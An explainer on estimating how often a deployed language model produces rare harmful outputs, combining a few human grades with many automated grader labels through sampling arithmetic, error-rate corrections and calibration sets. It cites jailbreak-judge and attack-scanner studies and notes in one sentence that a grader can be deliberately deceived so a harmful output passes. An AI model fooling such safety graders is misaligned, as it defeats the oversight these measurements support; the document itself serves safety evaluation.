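# Estimating how often a model produces rare harmful outputs from few human grades and many automated ones

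## What a harm rate is and why a small one needs so many human grades

The harm rate of a deployed language model is the share of its outputs that meet a stated definition of harmful. Content-safety teams call this prevalence. Commercial chatbots produce harmful outputs so rarely that developers quote the rate per 100,000 outputs, and to know whether a new model is safer than the old one, a developer has to measure the difference between two very small numbers. People can read only a small fraction of the outputs. An automated grader, usually a second language model with instructions for spotting harm, can grade nearly all of them, but it makes mistakes. Estimating the harm rate therefore means combining a few human grades with many automated ones, and the methods for doing so come mostly from survey sampling and epidemiology.

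In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report harm rates in ChatGPT for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Per 100,000 replies, an automated grader labeled 39.0 as hateful, 15.9 as complying with requests about violent crime, 13.7 as containing disallowed graphic violence and 3.7 as giving unsafe help on self-harm. These figures include the grader's errors, but they suggest that a realistic rate for a serious category is a few tens per 100,000 or lower.

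### Which outputs, over what period, by whose definition

A harm rate means little without a stated denominator. Suppose a model writes 1,000,000 responses in a month and 200 of them are harmful, a rate of 20 per 100,000 responses. Suppose also that the responses belong to 250,000 conversations among 50,000 users. Harmful responses cluster if a few users keep pressing for them, so all 200 might come from 160 conversations and 120 users. The same month then has a rate of 64 per 100,000 conversations, or 240 per 100,000 users.

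OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.07% of the users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures measure signs of distress in conversations, not harmful replies. They differ sevenfold because one is a share of users and the other is a share of messages. For suicide, the figures were 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages, but these also differ in what they count. The user figure covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit ones. Even a small percentage can represent many people, and The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that 0.07% of roughly 800 million weekly users is about 560,000.

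Platforms that host other people's posts must also choose whether to count items or views. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube measures violating videos. It distinguishes prevalence among uploads, where each video counts once, from prevalence among views, where each counts in proportion to its audience. Pinterest divides the day's views of violating items by the day's views of all items, as described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). If one item in 1,000 breaks the rules and draws 50 of 10,000 views, the rate is 100 per 100,000 items and 500 per 100,000 views. A private chat reply usually has one reader, so for chatbots the distinction matters mainly when users post the replies elsewhere.

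Failure rates differ much more between live traffic and test sets. Developers fill test sets with prompts that they expect to cause trouble, so the failure rate depends on how hard they made the set. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are real prompts that had previously induced misbehaviour. GPT-5.4 failed the harassment test 21.0% of the time on these prompts. In ChatGPT traffic, Williams and colleagues found 63.4 harassing replies per 100,000, a rate about 330 times lower. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, replies that assisted violent wrongdoing fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 in traffic, while the unsafe share on the Challenging Prompts rose from 2.1% to 2.9%.

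A harm rate measured on live traffic describes only the conversations and period sampled. The ChatGPT figures cover 12 to 26 March 2026 and include only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They leave out temporary chats, enterprise customers, employees, software that calls the model directly, and any conversation with a file attached. For earlier models in the series, the rate in a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between one model and the next. OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during that time, which makes that comparison harder to interpret.

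A harm rate also depends on what counts as harm. In OpenAI's scheme, an abusive reply aimed at a protected class is hate, and abuse aimed at anybody else is harassment, so a small shift in that boundary would change both rates. Trained people disagree even under a fixed definition. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, OpenAI found that they agreed 71–77% of the time. More sampling will not settle such disagreements. Researchers usually take the human verdict as the reference anyway, and Liu assumes that raters always give the correct answer, which makes the arithmetic of sampling much simpler.

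### Human grades and proxy labels

A human grade is one person's verdict on one output, and a proxy label is the automated grader's verdict, used where no human grade exists. User reports are a poor substitute for either. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports. Many harms go unreported, and some people do not report content they went looking for.

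In Pinterest's comparison, labelling with a language model cost about 95% less per thousand labels than human review and had about a hundred times the throughput. These differences explain the arrangement that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes as common in practice. A small set of outputs, called a calibration set, has both human grades and proxy labels, and a much larger set has only proxy labels.

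Two numbers describe the automated grader's mistakes. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of harmful outputs that it flags. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it leaves unflagged, and one minus specificity is the false-positive rate. Suppose a grader with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.999 checks the model with 200 harmful responses in a million. On average it catches 180 of the 200 and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless responses. Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, depends on both the grader and how common harm is. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For the same reason, a raw count of flags can badly overstate a low harm rate.

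An estimate can be wrong because of bias or variance. Bias is the difference between the true value and the average estimate over many repetitions of the sampling. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter across those repetitions. A uniform sample of human grades gives an unbiased estimate if the graders are right, but when harm is rare, the variance is very large relative to the rate. Proxy labels on a million responses give an estimate with almost no variance, but labelling another million does not reduce its bias. Some methods deliberately trade one for the other. Shen and colleagues, for example, accept a controlled bias to reduce variance. A confidence interval expresses the scatter as a range. A procedure for 95% intervals that works properly produces ranges that contain the true value in 95% of repetitions.

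### Why 100 harmful cases

Suppose that people grade n responses, that every response has the same chance of selection, and that the true harm rate is p. Each grade is 1 (harmful) with probability p and 0 otherwise, and a variable of that kind has variance p(1 − p). The number of harmful responses in the sample, k, then follows a binomial distribution with mean np. Because the variances of independent grades add up, its variance is np(1 − p). The natural estimate of the rate is k/n, and its standard error, roughly the typical distance between estimate and truth, is

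√( p(1 − p) / n ).

Dividing by p gives the error relative to the rate itself. When p is small, 1 − p is almost exactly 1, and what remains is

relative standard error ≈ 1 / √(np).

The expected number of harmful responses in the sample is np, so the relative error depends almost entirely on how many harmful responses people find, however many harmless ones they read. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so 100 harmful responses give a relative margin of 1.96/√100, or 19.6%. Liu gives the same figure as a working rule at YouTube, where a relative error of no more than 20% takes roughly 100 positive labels. If a standard error of 20% is acceptable, which means a 95% margin of about 40%, then 25 harmful responses are enough. A margin of 10% takes about 400.

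At a harm rate of 20 per 100,000, finding 100 harmful cases takes about 500,000 human grades of uniformly sampled responses. If half of all responses were harmful, 96 grades would give the same relative margin of error. The 500,000 figure assumes that the million responses represent the model's continuing traffic. If the question concerns only those million responses, about 325,000 grades are enough, because each grade leaves fewer responses unknown. That is still more than 160 times a budget of 2,000.

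With 2,000 grades, the formula gives a 95% margin of about 0.06 percentage points at this harm rate. That is small in absolute terms, but it is about three times the rate itself, which is 0.02%. McGrath and Burke, in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, stress the importance of defining the margin relative to the size of the proportion. The table below applies this relative definition to some of the GPT-5.4 rates that Williams and colleagues report, treating each as if it were the true rate.

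| Category | Rate per 100,000 | Uniform grades for 100 expected cases | Expected cases in 2,000 grades | Chance that 2,000 grades find none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 91,000 | 2.2 | 11% |
| Hate | 39.0 | 256,000 | 0.78 | 46% |
| The example above | 20 | 500,000 | 0.40 | 67% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 629,000 | 0.32 | 73% |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 2,700,000 | 0.07 | 93% |

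### What 2,000 grades can show

If the developer in the example has humans grade a uniform sample of 2,000 responses, the expected number of harmful ones is 0.4. The chance of finding none, which gives an estimate of zero, is (1 − 0.0002)^2000, or 67%. There is a 27% chance of finding one, which gives an estimate of 50 per 100,000, and a 6% chance of finding two or more, which gives 100 or above. No outcome gives an estimate near the true 20. The method is unbiased, because the estimates from many such samples would average exactly 20, but that is little help to a developer who draws one sample. YouTube had the same problem. Liu writes that, for its rarer policies, uniform samples contained no violating videos more often than not.

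The standard-error formula also fails when k = 0. The estimated rate and standard error are both 0, so the interval has no width, even though 2,000 grades with no harmful outputs don't prove that the model is harmless.

A better approach is to ask which harm rates are compatible with a clean sample. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n grades come back harmless is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%, since any higher rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

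p ≈ 3/n.

Doctors know this as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urge surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, provided n exceeds 30. They trace the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley, a Canadian statistician.

For 2,000 clean grades, the limit is 3/2,000, or 150 per 100,000. The developer can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence but can say very little about lower ones, so the million responses might contain anywhere from zero to 1,500 harmful ones. Lowering the limit to 20 per 100,000 takes 15,000 clean grades. If the true rate is at that limit, 15,000 grades will all be clean only 5% of the time.

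The limit is a ceiling, so it makes a poor estimate of the harm rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, describes regulatory guidance that uses 3/n to assign a frequency to some side effects found only after a drug is on sale, and warns that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. The limit can also be too low if graders miss harmful responses. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical evidence, advises reviewers who find a count of zero to consider how thorough the detection methods were. If human graders miss half of the harmful responses they read, 2,000 clean grades put the ceiling at 300 per 100,000.

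A developer with 2,000 human grades can also have an automated grader label all 1,000,000 responses cheaply, and use some of the human grades to measure its errors. Even a million labels can be too few for very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million responses will be absent from a random million about 90% of the time. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which relied on automated labels for its rates, reports that its experiments could not measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The developer can also have people grade mostly responses that look risky, as long as every response has some chance of selection and the calculation weights each graded response according to how likely it was to be selected.

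## How automated graders err when harm is rare

A raw count of an automated grader's flags can badly overstate a low harm rate, or understate it if the grader misses enough harm. The direction and size of the error depend on the grader and the true harm rate.

### What a raw count of flags measures

Let p be the harm rate. A grader flags harmful responses at a rate equal to its sensitivity and harmless ones at its false-positive rate, so the expected flagged share is

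flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate.

In the running example, the first term is 0.0002 × 0.90, or 180 flags in a million responses. The second is 0.9998 × 0.001, or about 1,000 flags. The grader therefore flags about 1,180 responses, and a developer who counted every flag as a harmful response would report a rate of 118 per 100,000, about six times the true rate of 20. Only 180 of the 1,180 flagged responses are harmful, so the grader's precision is 15%.

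Subtracting p from the flagged share gives the bias of the raw count:

bias = (1 − p) × false-positive rate − p × (1 − sensitivity).

The first part is the false flags, about 1,000 in the example, and the second is the missed harmful responses, of which there are only 20. In the table below, the grader stays the same and only the harm rate changes.

| True rate per 100,000 | True flags per million | False flags per million | Raw count per 100,000 | Precision | Raw count ÷ true rate |
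|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 450,000 | 500 | 45,050 | 99.9% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 999 | 90% | 1.00 |
| 100 | 900 | 999 | 190 | 47% | 1.9 |
| 20 | 180 | 1,000 | 118 | 15% | 5.9 |
| 2 | 18 | 1,000 | 102 | 1.8% | 51 |

As harm becomes rarer, true flags fall in proportion, but false flags hardly change. This grader would flag about 100 of every 100,000 responses from a model that never produced a harmful one. The last column equals sensitivity divided by precision, so the raw count is right only when those two are equal. For this grader, that happens when about 990 of every 100,000 responses are harmful, because the number of false flags then equals the number of harmful responses it misses. At higher rates of harm, misses outnumber false flags, so the count is too low.

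When harm is rare, a grader undercounts it only if its false-positive rate is extremely low. With 20 harmful responses per 100,000 and a sensitivity of 0.90, the false-positive rate would have to be below about 1 in 50,000. A grader that misses more harm can undercount at a higher false-positive rate. For example, if a grader has a sensitivity of 0.20 and wrongly flags 1 harmless response in 100,000, it raises about 40 true flags and 10 false ones per million responses. The developer then reports a harm rate of 5 per 100,000, a quarter of the true rate. The grader's precision is 80%, so a manual check of the flagged responses would look reassuring.

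Raw counts also change little when a model really improves. If a new model halves the number of harmful responses from 200 to 100 in a million, the original grader's flags fall from 1,180 to 1,090, a drop of 8%. A fall in the false-positive rate from 0.100% to 0.091% would produce the same drop with no change in harm. A grader's error rates can differ between evaluated models.

The flagged share limits the false-positive rate, because false flags can't outnumber all flags. Williams and colleagues' grader labelled 3.7 replies per 100,000 in ChatGPT traffic as unsafe help on self-harm, so it wrongly flagged at most about 4 in 100,000 harmless replies for that category. The true rate of unsafe replies could still be zero if every flag was wrong, or well above 3.7 per 100,000 if the grader missed most of the unsafe replies.

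### Measured errors on harmful content

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four graders on 596 model responses from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao treated the majority label as correct. One grader was a classifier that HarmBench's developers had trained for this task, and the other three were small general-purpose language models with a short grading prompt. Gao reports precision and recall, which imply that about 270 of the responses were harmful. The false-positive rates below are calculated from these figures. The last column applies each grader's error rates to a harm rate of 20 per 100,000.

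| Grader | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Share of the test set flagged (45% was harmful) | Raw count per 100,000 at a true rate of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 16% | 53% | 16,000 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 13% | 36% | 12,600 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.9% | 8% | 920 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.6% | 3% | 610 |

On the test set, the classifier overcounts harm and the three language models undercount it. If only 20 in 100,000 responses were harmful, all four would overcount, even Qwen2.5-3B, which missed 94% of the harmful responses in the test set. The classifier's precision would fall from 83.5% to about 0.1%. Gao recommends multiplying a reported rate by the grader's precision. This works well for the classifier on the test set, where 53% × 0.835 is 44%, close to the true 45%. At the lower rate, the classifier would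 report 16,000 per 100,000, and the correction would lower that only to about 13,300, because the 0.835 was measured on a set in which nearly half the responses were harmful.

The last column probably exaggerates what would happen in ordinary use. Every HarmBench response is a reply to a harmful request, while most chatbot replies are to everyday requests and should be much easier to grade. Some of the false-positive rates are also very uncertain. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B is based on three false flags, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.7%. Gao did not tune the prompts for the language models, so the wording may explain part of their low recall.

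Precision can be poor even where harm is fairly common. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected outputs from deliberate attacks on four open models and had people regrade 6,642 that an automated grader called StrongREJECT had flagged. People judged only 1,437 of them harmful, a precision of 22%. On a balanced set drawn from these outputs, four other graders were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. This result makes the graders look worse than they are, because the set contained only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged and so left out most of the plain refusals they would easily have marked harmless. But on several kinds of request the four agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, which is more worrying for anyone hoping to replace human grades with a panel of graders.

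Different graders can also give different results on the same outputs. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, an open-source tool that automatically attacks a model and reports how often the attacks succeed. They ran it on three models and graded about 23,000 responses twice, once with Garak's own graders, which mostly follow fixed rules such as keyword matching, and once with the language model Grok-4.1. The verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six. The researchers then used GPT-5.2 as a reference for the 22 categories. Grok-4.1 matched it 89% of the time and Garak's graders 72%, although Garak's graders matched it more often in four categories. A majority vote of three language models matched it 88% of the time.

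Erez and colleagues compared grades from GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than the ones Gao tested, with their first author's labels on 200 responses. GPT-5.2 matched 93% of the labels, with 10 false positives and 4 false negatives. Since the false negatives were successful attacks, at most 196 of the responses were failed attacks, and the false-positive rate in this sample was at least 5%. Seven of the ten false positives came from two categories in which GPT-5.2 tended to count partial success as success. A clearer definition might remove many of those errors, but we can't tell from one person's labels on 200 responses how low the rate would then be.

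The RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) also finds that stronger models grade better if the prompt suits them. It compares graders on 596 HarmBench responses, each scored by how many of three people called it harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.098 for GPT-4.1 with the benchmark's own rubric and 0.346 for Prometheus, an older model built for grading. After software optimised GPT-4.1's prompt on synthetic examples, its error rose to 0.469, higher than Prometheus's. An average error combines false flags and missed harm, so these figures don't give a sensitivity or a specificity.

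Features unrelated to harm can sway graders too. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 language models, mostly from 2024, which of two replies was safer, and varied surface features such as apologetic wording, cited sources, length and the order of the replies. When the replies were otherwise identical, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic one by a net 97 percentage points. In more realistic comparisons between two models' replies, apologies shifted the result by at most 15 points and order by up to 29. Three of the 11 graders also changed between 3% and 6% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated the task. Graders that agreed more closely with people were not reliably more robust.

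These percentages come from comparisons between pairs of replies, so they don't translate into false-positive rates. They do show one source of the bias that more labels cannot reduce, because a grader that misreads a certain style of reply will misread it throughout the million responses. Gao also shows that someone who wants a harmful output to pass can deliberately deceive a grader.

### Why a half-harmful test set says little about false positives

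On a test set that is half harmful, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The grader in the running example would score 94.95%. With a false-positive rate ten times higher, it would score 94.5%, and with one ten times lower, 94.995%. Few test sets are large enough to distinguish these scores. On the million responses, however, the three versions would give raw counts of 118, 1,018 and 28 per 100,000.

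A developer learns little about such low error rates from a small test set, even when looking at false positives separately. Suppose the set contains 300 harmless outputs and the grader flags none of them. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 false flags in a million. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 harmless outputs with no false flags. Measuring a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 20% takes about 100 false flags, and so about 100,000 human grades of harmless outputs. If the developer in the example uses all 2,000 human grades on randomly chosen responses, they can expect to find about two false flags and have a 14% chance of finding none.

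The harmless outputs used to measure a grader's false-positive rate must also resemble the traffic in question. The rate depends on the grader, its prompt, the material it receives (the reply alone, or the model's reasoning as well) and the outputs it grades, so a rate measured on refusals and half-answers to dangerous requests may not apply to other traffic. Rates can differ greatly. The ceiling of about 4 in 100,000 for OpenAI's self-harm grader is more than a thousand times lower than the 5% minimum for GPT-5.2 on attack outputs, although the graders and the definitions of failure also differed.

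Accuracy on a realistic mix has the opposite problem, because almost all the outputs are harmless. A grader that never flagged anything would be right on 99.98% of the responses in the running example. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) reports a small case of this in a pilot with 54 outputs. A language-model grader agreed with the author's labels between 66.7% and 98.1% of the time, depending on the type of label, but matched none of his labels on the few outputs he had marked as risky. The pilot illustrates the problem, but with so few outputs and a single human labeller, it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

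### When people could defend more than one grade

All of these error rates are calculated as if the human verdict were always correct, but the formula for the flagged share applies to human graders too. Suppose they catch every harmful response and wrongly flag only 1 harmless response in 10,000. If they read all 1,000,000 responses, they would report about 300 harmful ones instead of 200. The reference count would be too high by half because of an error rate that nobody would notice in everyday grading.

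Raters can disagree without either being wrong, because a response may be ambiguous or the instructions may allow more than one reasonable reading. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls such rating tasks indeterminate. It compares the usual practice of making raters choose a single answer, even if they think two are defensible, with asking them to mark every answer they consider reasonable.

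Suppose that 30 of 100 raters think a response is clearly harmful, 40 think it is clearly harmless and 30 could defend either answer. If raters must choose one answer and two-thirds of the undecided raters choose "harmless", 40 raters answer "harmful". If raters can mark both answers, 60 mark "harmful". A developer who counts a response as harmful when at least half the raters say so would count this one as harmless in the first case and harmful in the second.

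Guerdan and colleagues model a rater's single answer as depending on which answers the rater would accept after careful thought, any errors the rater makes, and how the rater chooses when several answers seem acceptable. They prove that, even without rater errors, single answers cannot reveal the full set of acceptable ones unless the form gives every combination its own option, such as "maybe" for a response that could be either. In their simulations, forced choices led to lower estimates of prevalence than full sets of acceptable answers. With only one rating per item, 30% of decisions about which items to allow differed from those based on the whole population of raters.

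These simulations deliberately contained many ambiguous items, so the 30% does not estimate the error rate for chatbot traffic. The researchers also examined Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The estimated prevalence of toxicity depended on two numbers. One was how often raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", which cannot be determined from the existing ratings. The other was the share of raters needed to count a comment as toxic, which is a policy decision. Methods that combine human and automated grades have the same problem if they treat a single human rating as the truth.

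When harm is rare, borderline cases could easily outnumber clear ones. If 200 responses in a million are clearly harmful and another 200 could reasonably be judged either way, the harm rate is between 20 and 40 per 100,000, depending on how borderline cases are counted. Giving raters a "maybe" option shows how many cases are borderline. In the simulations, one rating per item with that option was also as useful for choosing a grader as three ratings without it.

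### Separating the grader's effect from the model's

Suppose a developer has human and automated grades for responses from two models, and the automated grades are lower for one of them. That model might really behave differently, or the grader might treat its outputs differently. In *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, propose a regression that estimates both effects together. For a yes-or-no verdict on harm, a version of it is

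log-odds of a "harmful" verdict = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model + β₃(grader, model) + β₄(item).

The log-odds of a probability q is ln(q/(1 − q)), which has no upper or lower limit, so effects can be added on this scale. The grader variable is +1 for the automated grader and −1 for a human, so the two differ by 2β₁ on average. The model variable is coded the same way, so 2β₂ is the difference between the two models. The third effect, β₃, measures whether a particular grader is unusually harsh or lenient toward a particular model, as when a language model favours its own family's outputs. The item term allows some questions to draw harmful answers more often than others. Dubois and colleagues add such terms in stages and compare how well the resulting regressions predict held-out data.

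The regression is Bayesian. It starts from a prior distribution for each effect and updates it with the data, giving a range of plausible values. With several people and several automated graders, it can group them as human or automated. The estimates for graders with few grades then also draw on data from the rest of their group.

Two graders may disagree because their verdicts are erratic or because one is consistently stricter, and ordinary agreement scores do not separate these two causes. Dubois and colleagues simulated human and automated scores that agreed very poorly. Agreement rose substantially after they subtracted each grader's average tendency. Most of the disagreement had come from a consistent difference in strictness, which is easier to correct than random error.

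The paper's examples use simulated data, typically 100 responses with scores from 1 to 10. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a short summary of the work, says the method also suits pass-or-fail grades. When harm is rare, the third effect is easy to misread. Suppose model A produces 20 harmful responses per 100,000 and model B produces 10, and that people grade both perfectly. The grader from the running example would report 118 and 109. The human count halves while the automated count falls by 8%, so the regression fits the data only if it includes a grader-by-model effect. A developer might conclude that the grader is biased against model B, even though its sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models.

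The developer can avoid this by using the human verdict on each response to predict the automated one. This regression estimates how often the grader flags harmless responses and how often it flags harmful ones (its sensitivity), and the developer can use it to test whether either rate differs between models. But estimating sensitivity requires harmful responses that people have graded. A random sample of 100 responses from the running example would contain no harmful ones 98% of the time, and the estimate of sensitivity would then come entirely from the prior.

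## Correcting the automated count with measured error rates

A developer who has measured an automated grader's sensitivity and specificity can use them to estimate the harm rate from the share of responses the grader flags. This correction works well for common categories, but when only 20 responses per 100,000 are harmful, it requires a far more precise estimate of the false-positive rate than 2,000 human grades can provide.

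### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Collecting the terms in the harm rate, p, turns the earlier formula for the flagged share into

flagged share = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity).

The first bracket is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often. Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / J.

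Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for disease screening. The numerator subtracts the false flags the grader would raise if every output were harmless. Dividing by J then scales up the remainder, mainly to account for harmful outputs the grader missed. In the running example, subtracting 1,000 from 1,180 flags leaves 180, and dividing by 0.899 gives 200, the true number of harmful responses.

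Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* (2026) applies the estimator to a common category. The job-search company wanted to know what share of its poor job recommendations it could fix with information its system could already represent. A language model labelled about 4,000 records and put the share at 56.4%. People checked about 100 of them, which gave a sensitivity of 73.5% and a specificity of 77.8%. The corrected share was 66.6%, with a 95% interval from 47.9% to 85.3%, which was wide but sufficient for the company's decision.

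The interval has to allow for error in every measured quantity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the approximation

variance ≈ [ F(1 − F)/N + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / J².

Here F is the flagged share among N automated grades, f is the false-positive rate measured on m₀ harmless outputs, and s is the sensitivity measured on m₁ harmful ones. Each of the three terms is the contribution of one of these measurements. For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each set of calibration results. They also cut the interval off at 0 and 1.

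In simulations using graders with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, 200 calibration labels and 10,000 repetitions, the interval's coverage stayed close to 95% for true rates from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. Intervals around the raw count almost always missed the true rate. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, coverage was between 95% and 99% for six models. Those intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, and the lowest simulated rate above zero was 5%, so neither test shows that the method can measure a rate as low as 0.02%.

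### What the correction costs when harm is rare

Suppose the developer in the running example spends the 2,000 human grades on a calibration set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless outputs. The month's traffic contains only 200 harmful outputs, so at least 800 must come from elsewhere, such as deliberate attacks on the model. Even if the grader catches these at the same rate as harmful outputs in ordinary traffic, the variance formula gives the following result.

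| Measured quantity | Measured on | Contribution to the standard error, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | 1,000,000 automated grades | 3.8 |
| False-positive rate | 1,000 harmless outputs | 111 |
| Sensitivity | 1,000 harmful outputs | 0.2 |
| All three together | | 111 |

The standard error is more than five times the true rate, and almost all of it comes from the false-positive rate. The raw count would be too high by 98 per 100,000. The correction removes this bias but makes the typical error slightly larger. Epidemiologists have long known of this risk. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 analysis by Matthias Greiner which found that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one.

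To reduce the false-positive rate's contribution to the standard error to 5 per 100,000, people would have to grade about 494,000 harmless outputs. The correction would then be pointless, because with that many human grades of randomly chosen outputs, the developer could estimate the rate of harmful outputs directly with a standard error of 2 per 100,000.

Lee and colleagues work out when calibrating a grader beats counting harm directly with the same number of human grades. For a large budget and unlimited automated grades, calibration has the lower variance if

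p(1 − p) ≥ [ (1 − p) × f(1 − f) + p × s(1 − s) ] / J².

If sensitivity and specificity are equal and harm is rare, this condition requires the grader's error rate to be below the harm rate. At a harm rate of 20 per 100,000 and a sensitivity of 0.90, the false-positive rate must be below about 14 per 100,000. The example's grader has a false-positive rate of 100 per 100,000. None of the seven graders that Lee and colleagues tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Both benchmarks concern which answer people prefer, where p is far from zero.

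A better split of the calibration labels helps a little. Lee and colleagues' rule for the ratio of harmless to harmful outputs is

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/F − 1) × √( f / (1 − s) ).

For the example's grader, the ratio is about 85 to 1, or 1,977 harmless outputs and 23 harmful ones, and the standard error falls from 111 to 79. The developer doesn't know f and s in advance, so the procedure starts with a pilot of about ten outputs of each kind. Ten harmless outputs are too few to distinguish a false-positive rate of 0.1% from one of several percent, but in this example the flagged share is so low that nearly all the remaining labels go to harmless outputs anyway. Grading 2,000 random outputs and counting the harmful ones directly has a standard error of 32, although such a sample usually contains no harmful outputs, as the first section showed.

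A high J doesn't guarantee a precise estimate when harm is rare. In simulations by Indeed of graders with J at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, estimates became much more erratic as J fell, because errors grow roughly in proportion to 1/J. The true rate in those simulations was 30%, but when it is 20 per 100,000, the false-positive rate matters more. A grader that misses half of all harm but wrongly flags only 1 harmless response in 100,000 has a J of 0.5, compared with 0.899 for the example's grader. Yet it would need only about 16,000 labels on harmless responses, while the example's grader needs 494,000.

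### Estimates below zero

The estimate is negative whenever the measured false-positive rate exceeds the flagged share. With 1,000 harmless outputs in the calibration set, each additional false flag lowers the estimate by about 111 per 100,000. The table uses a fixed flagged share of 118 per 100,000 and a fixed sensitivity of 0.90.

| False flags among 1,000 harmless outputs | Chance | Estimate per 100,000 | Estimate with negatives set to zero |
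|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 131 | 131 |
| 1 | 37% | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 18% | −91 | 0 |
| 3 or more | 8% | −203 or lower | 0 |

A harm rate can't be negative, but replacing negative estimates with zero biases the average upward, because those estimates balance the ones that are too high. Over many calibration sets, the average is about 20 if negative estimates are kept and about 56 if they are set to zero. A developer who sets negative monthly estimates to zero, using a fresh calibration set each month, and then averages the year would report nearly three times the true rate. The unaltered estimates are better for averaging and for comparing models.

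Truncation also makes the result look more certain than it is. Suppose the calibration set contains one false flag, the number that happens to give the right answer. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives an interval of about −401 to 216 per 100,000, which they would report as 0 to 216. A harm rate can't be negative, but the size of the part below zero shows how uncertain the estimate is.

A large negative estimate can also mean that the calibration set doesn't resemble the traffic. If the harmless outputs in the calibration set are mostly half-answers to dangerous requests, the grader might wrongly flag 1% of them, and the estimate would be about −990 per 100,000. More labels of the same kind would only narrow the interval around that estimate until the whole interval lay below zero. Truncating it at zero would then make the harm rate appear to be exactly zero.

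### When a developer can reuse a calibration set

Rogan–Gladen uses the calibration set only to estimate the grader's two error rates, so the set can contain any proportion of harmful outputs. Lee and colleagues ran a simulation in which the true rate was 50% in the test data and ranged from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased, but the alternatives were biased whenever the two rates differed. One of these alternatives was the estimator used in prediction-powered inference (PPI), which subtracts the grader's average error from its average label. A developer can therefore deliberately collect harmful outputs for the calibration set and keep using the same set after the harm rate changes.

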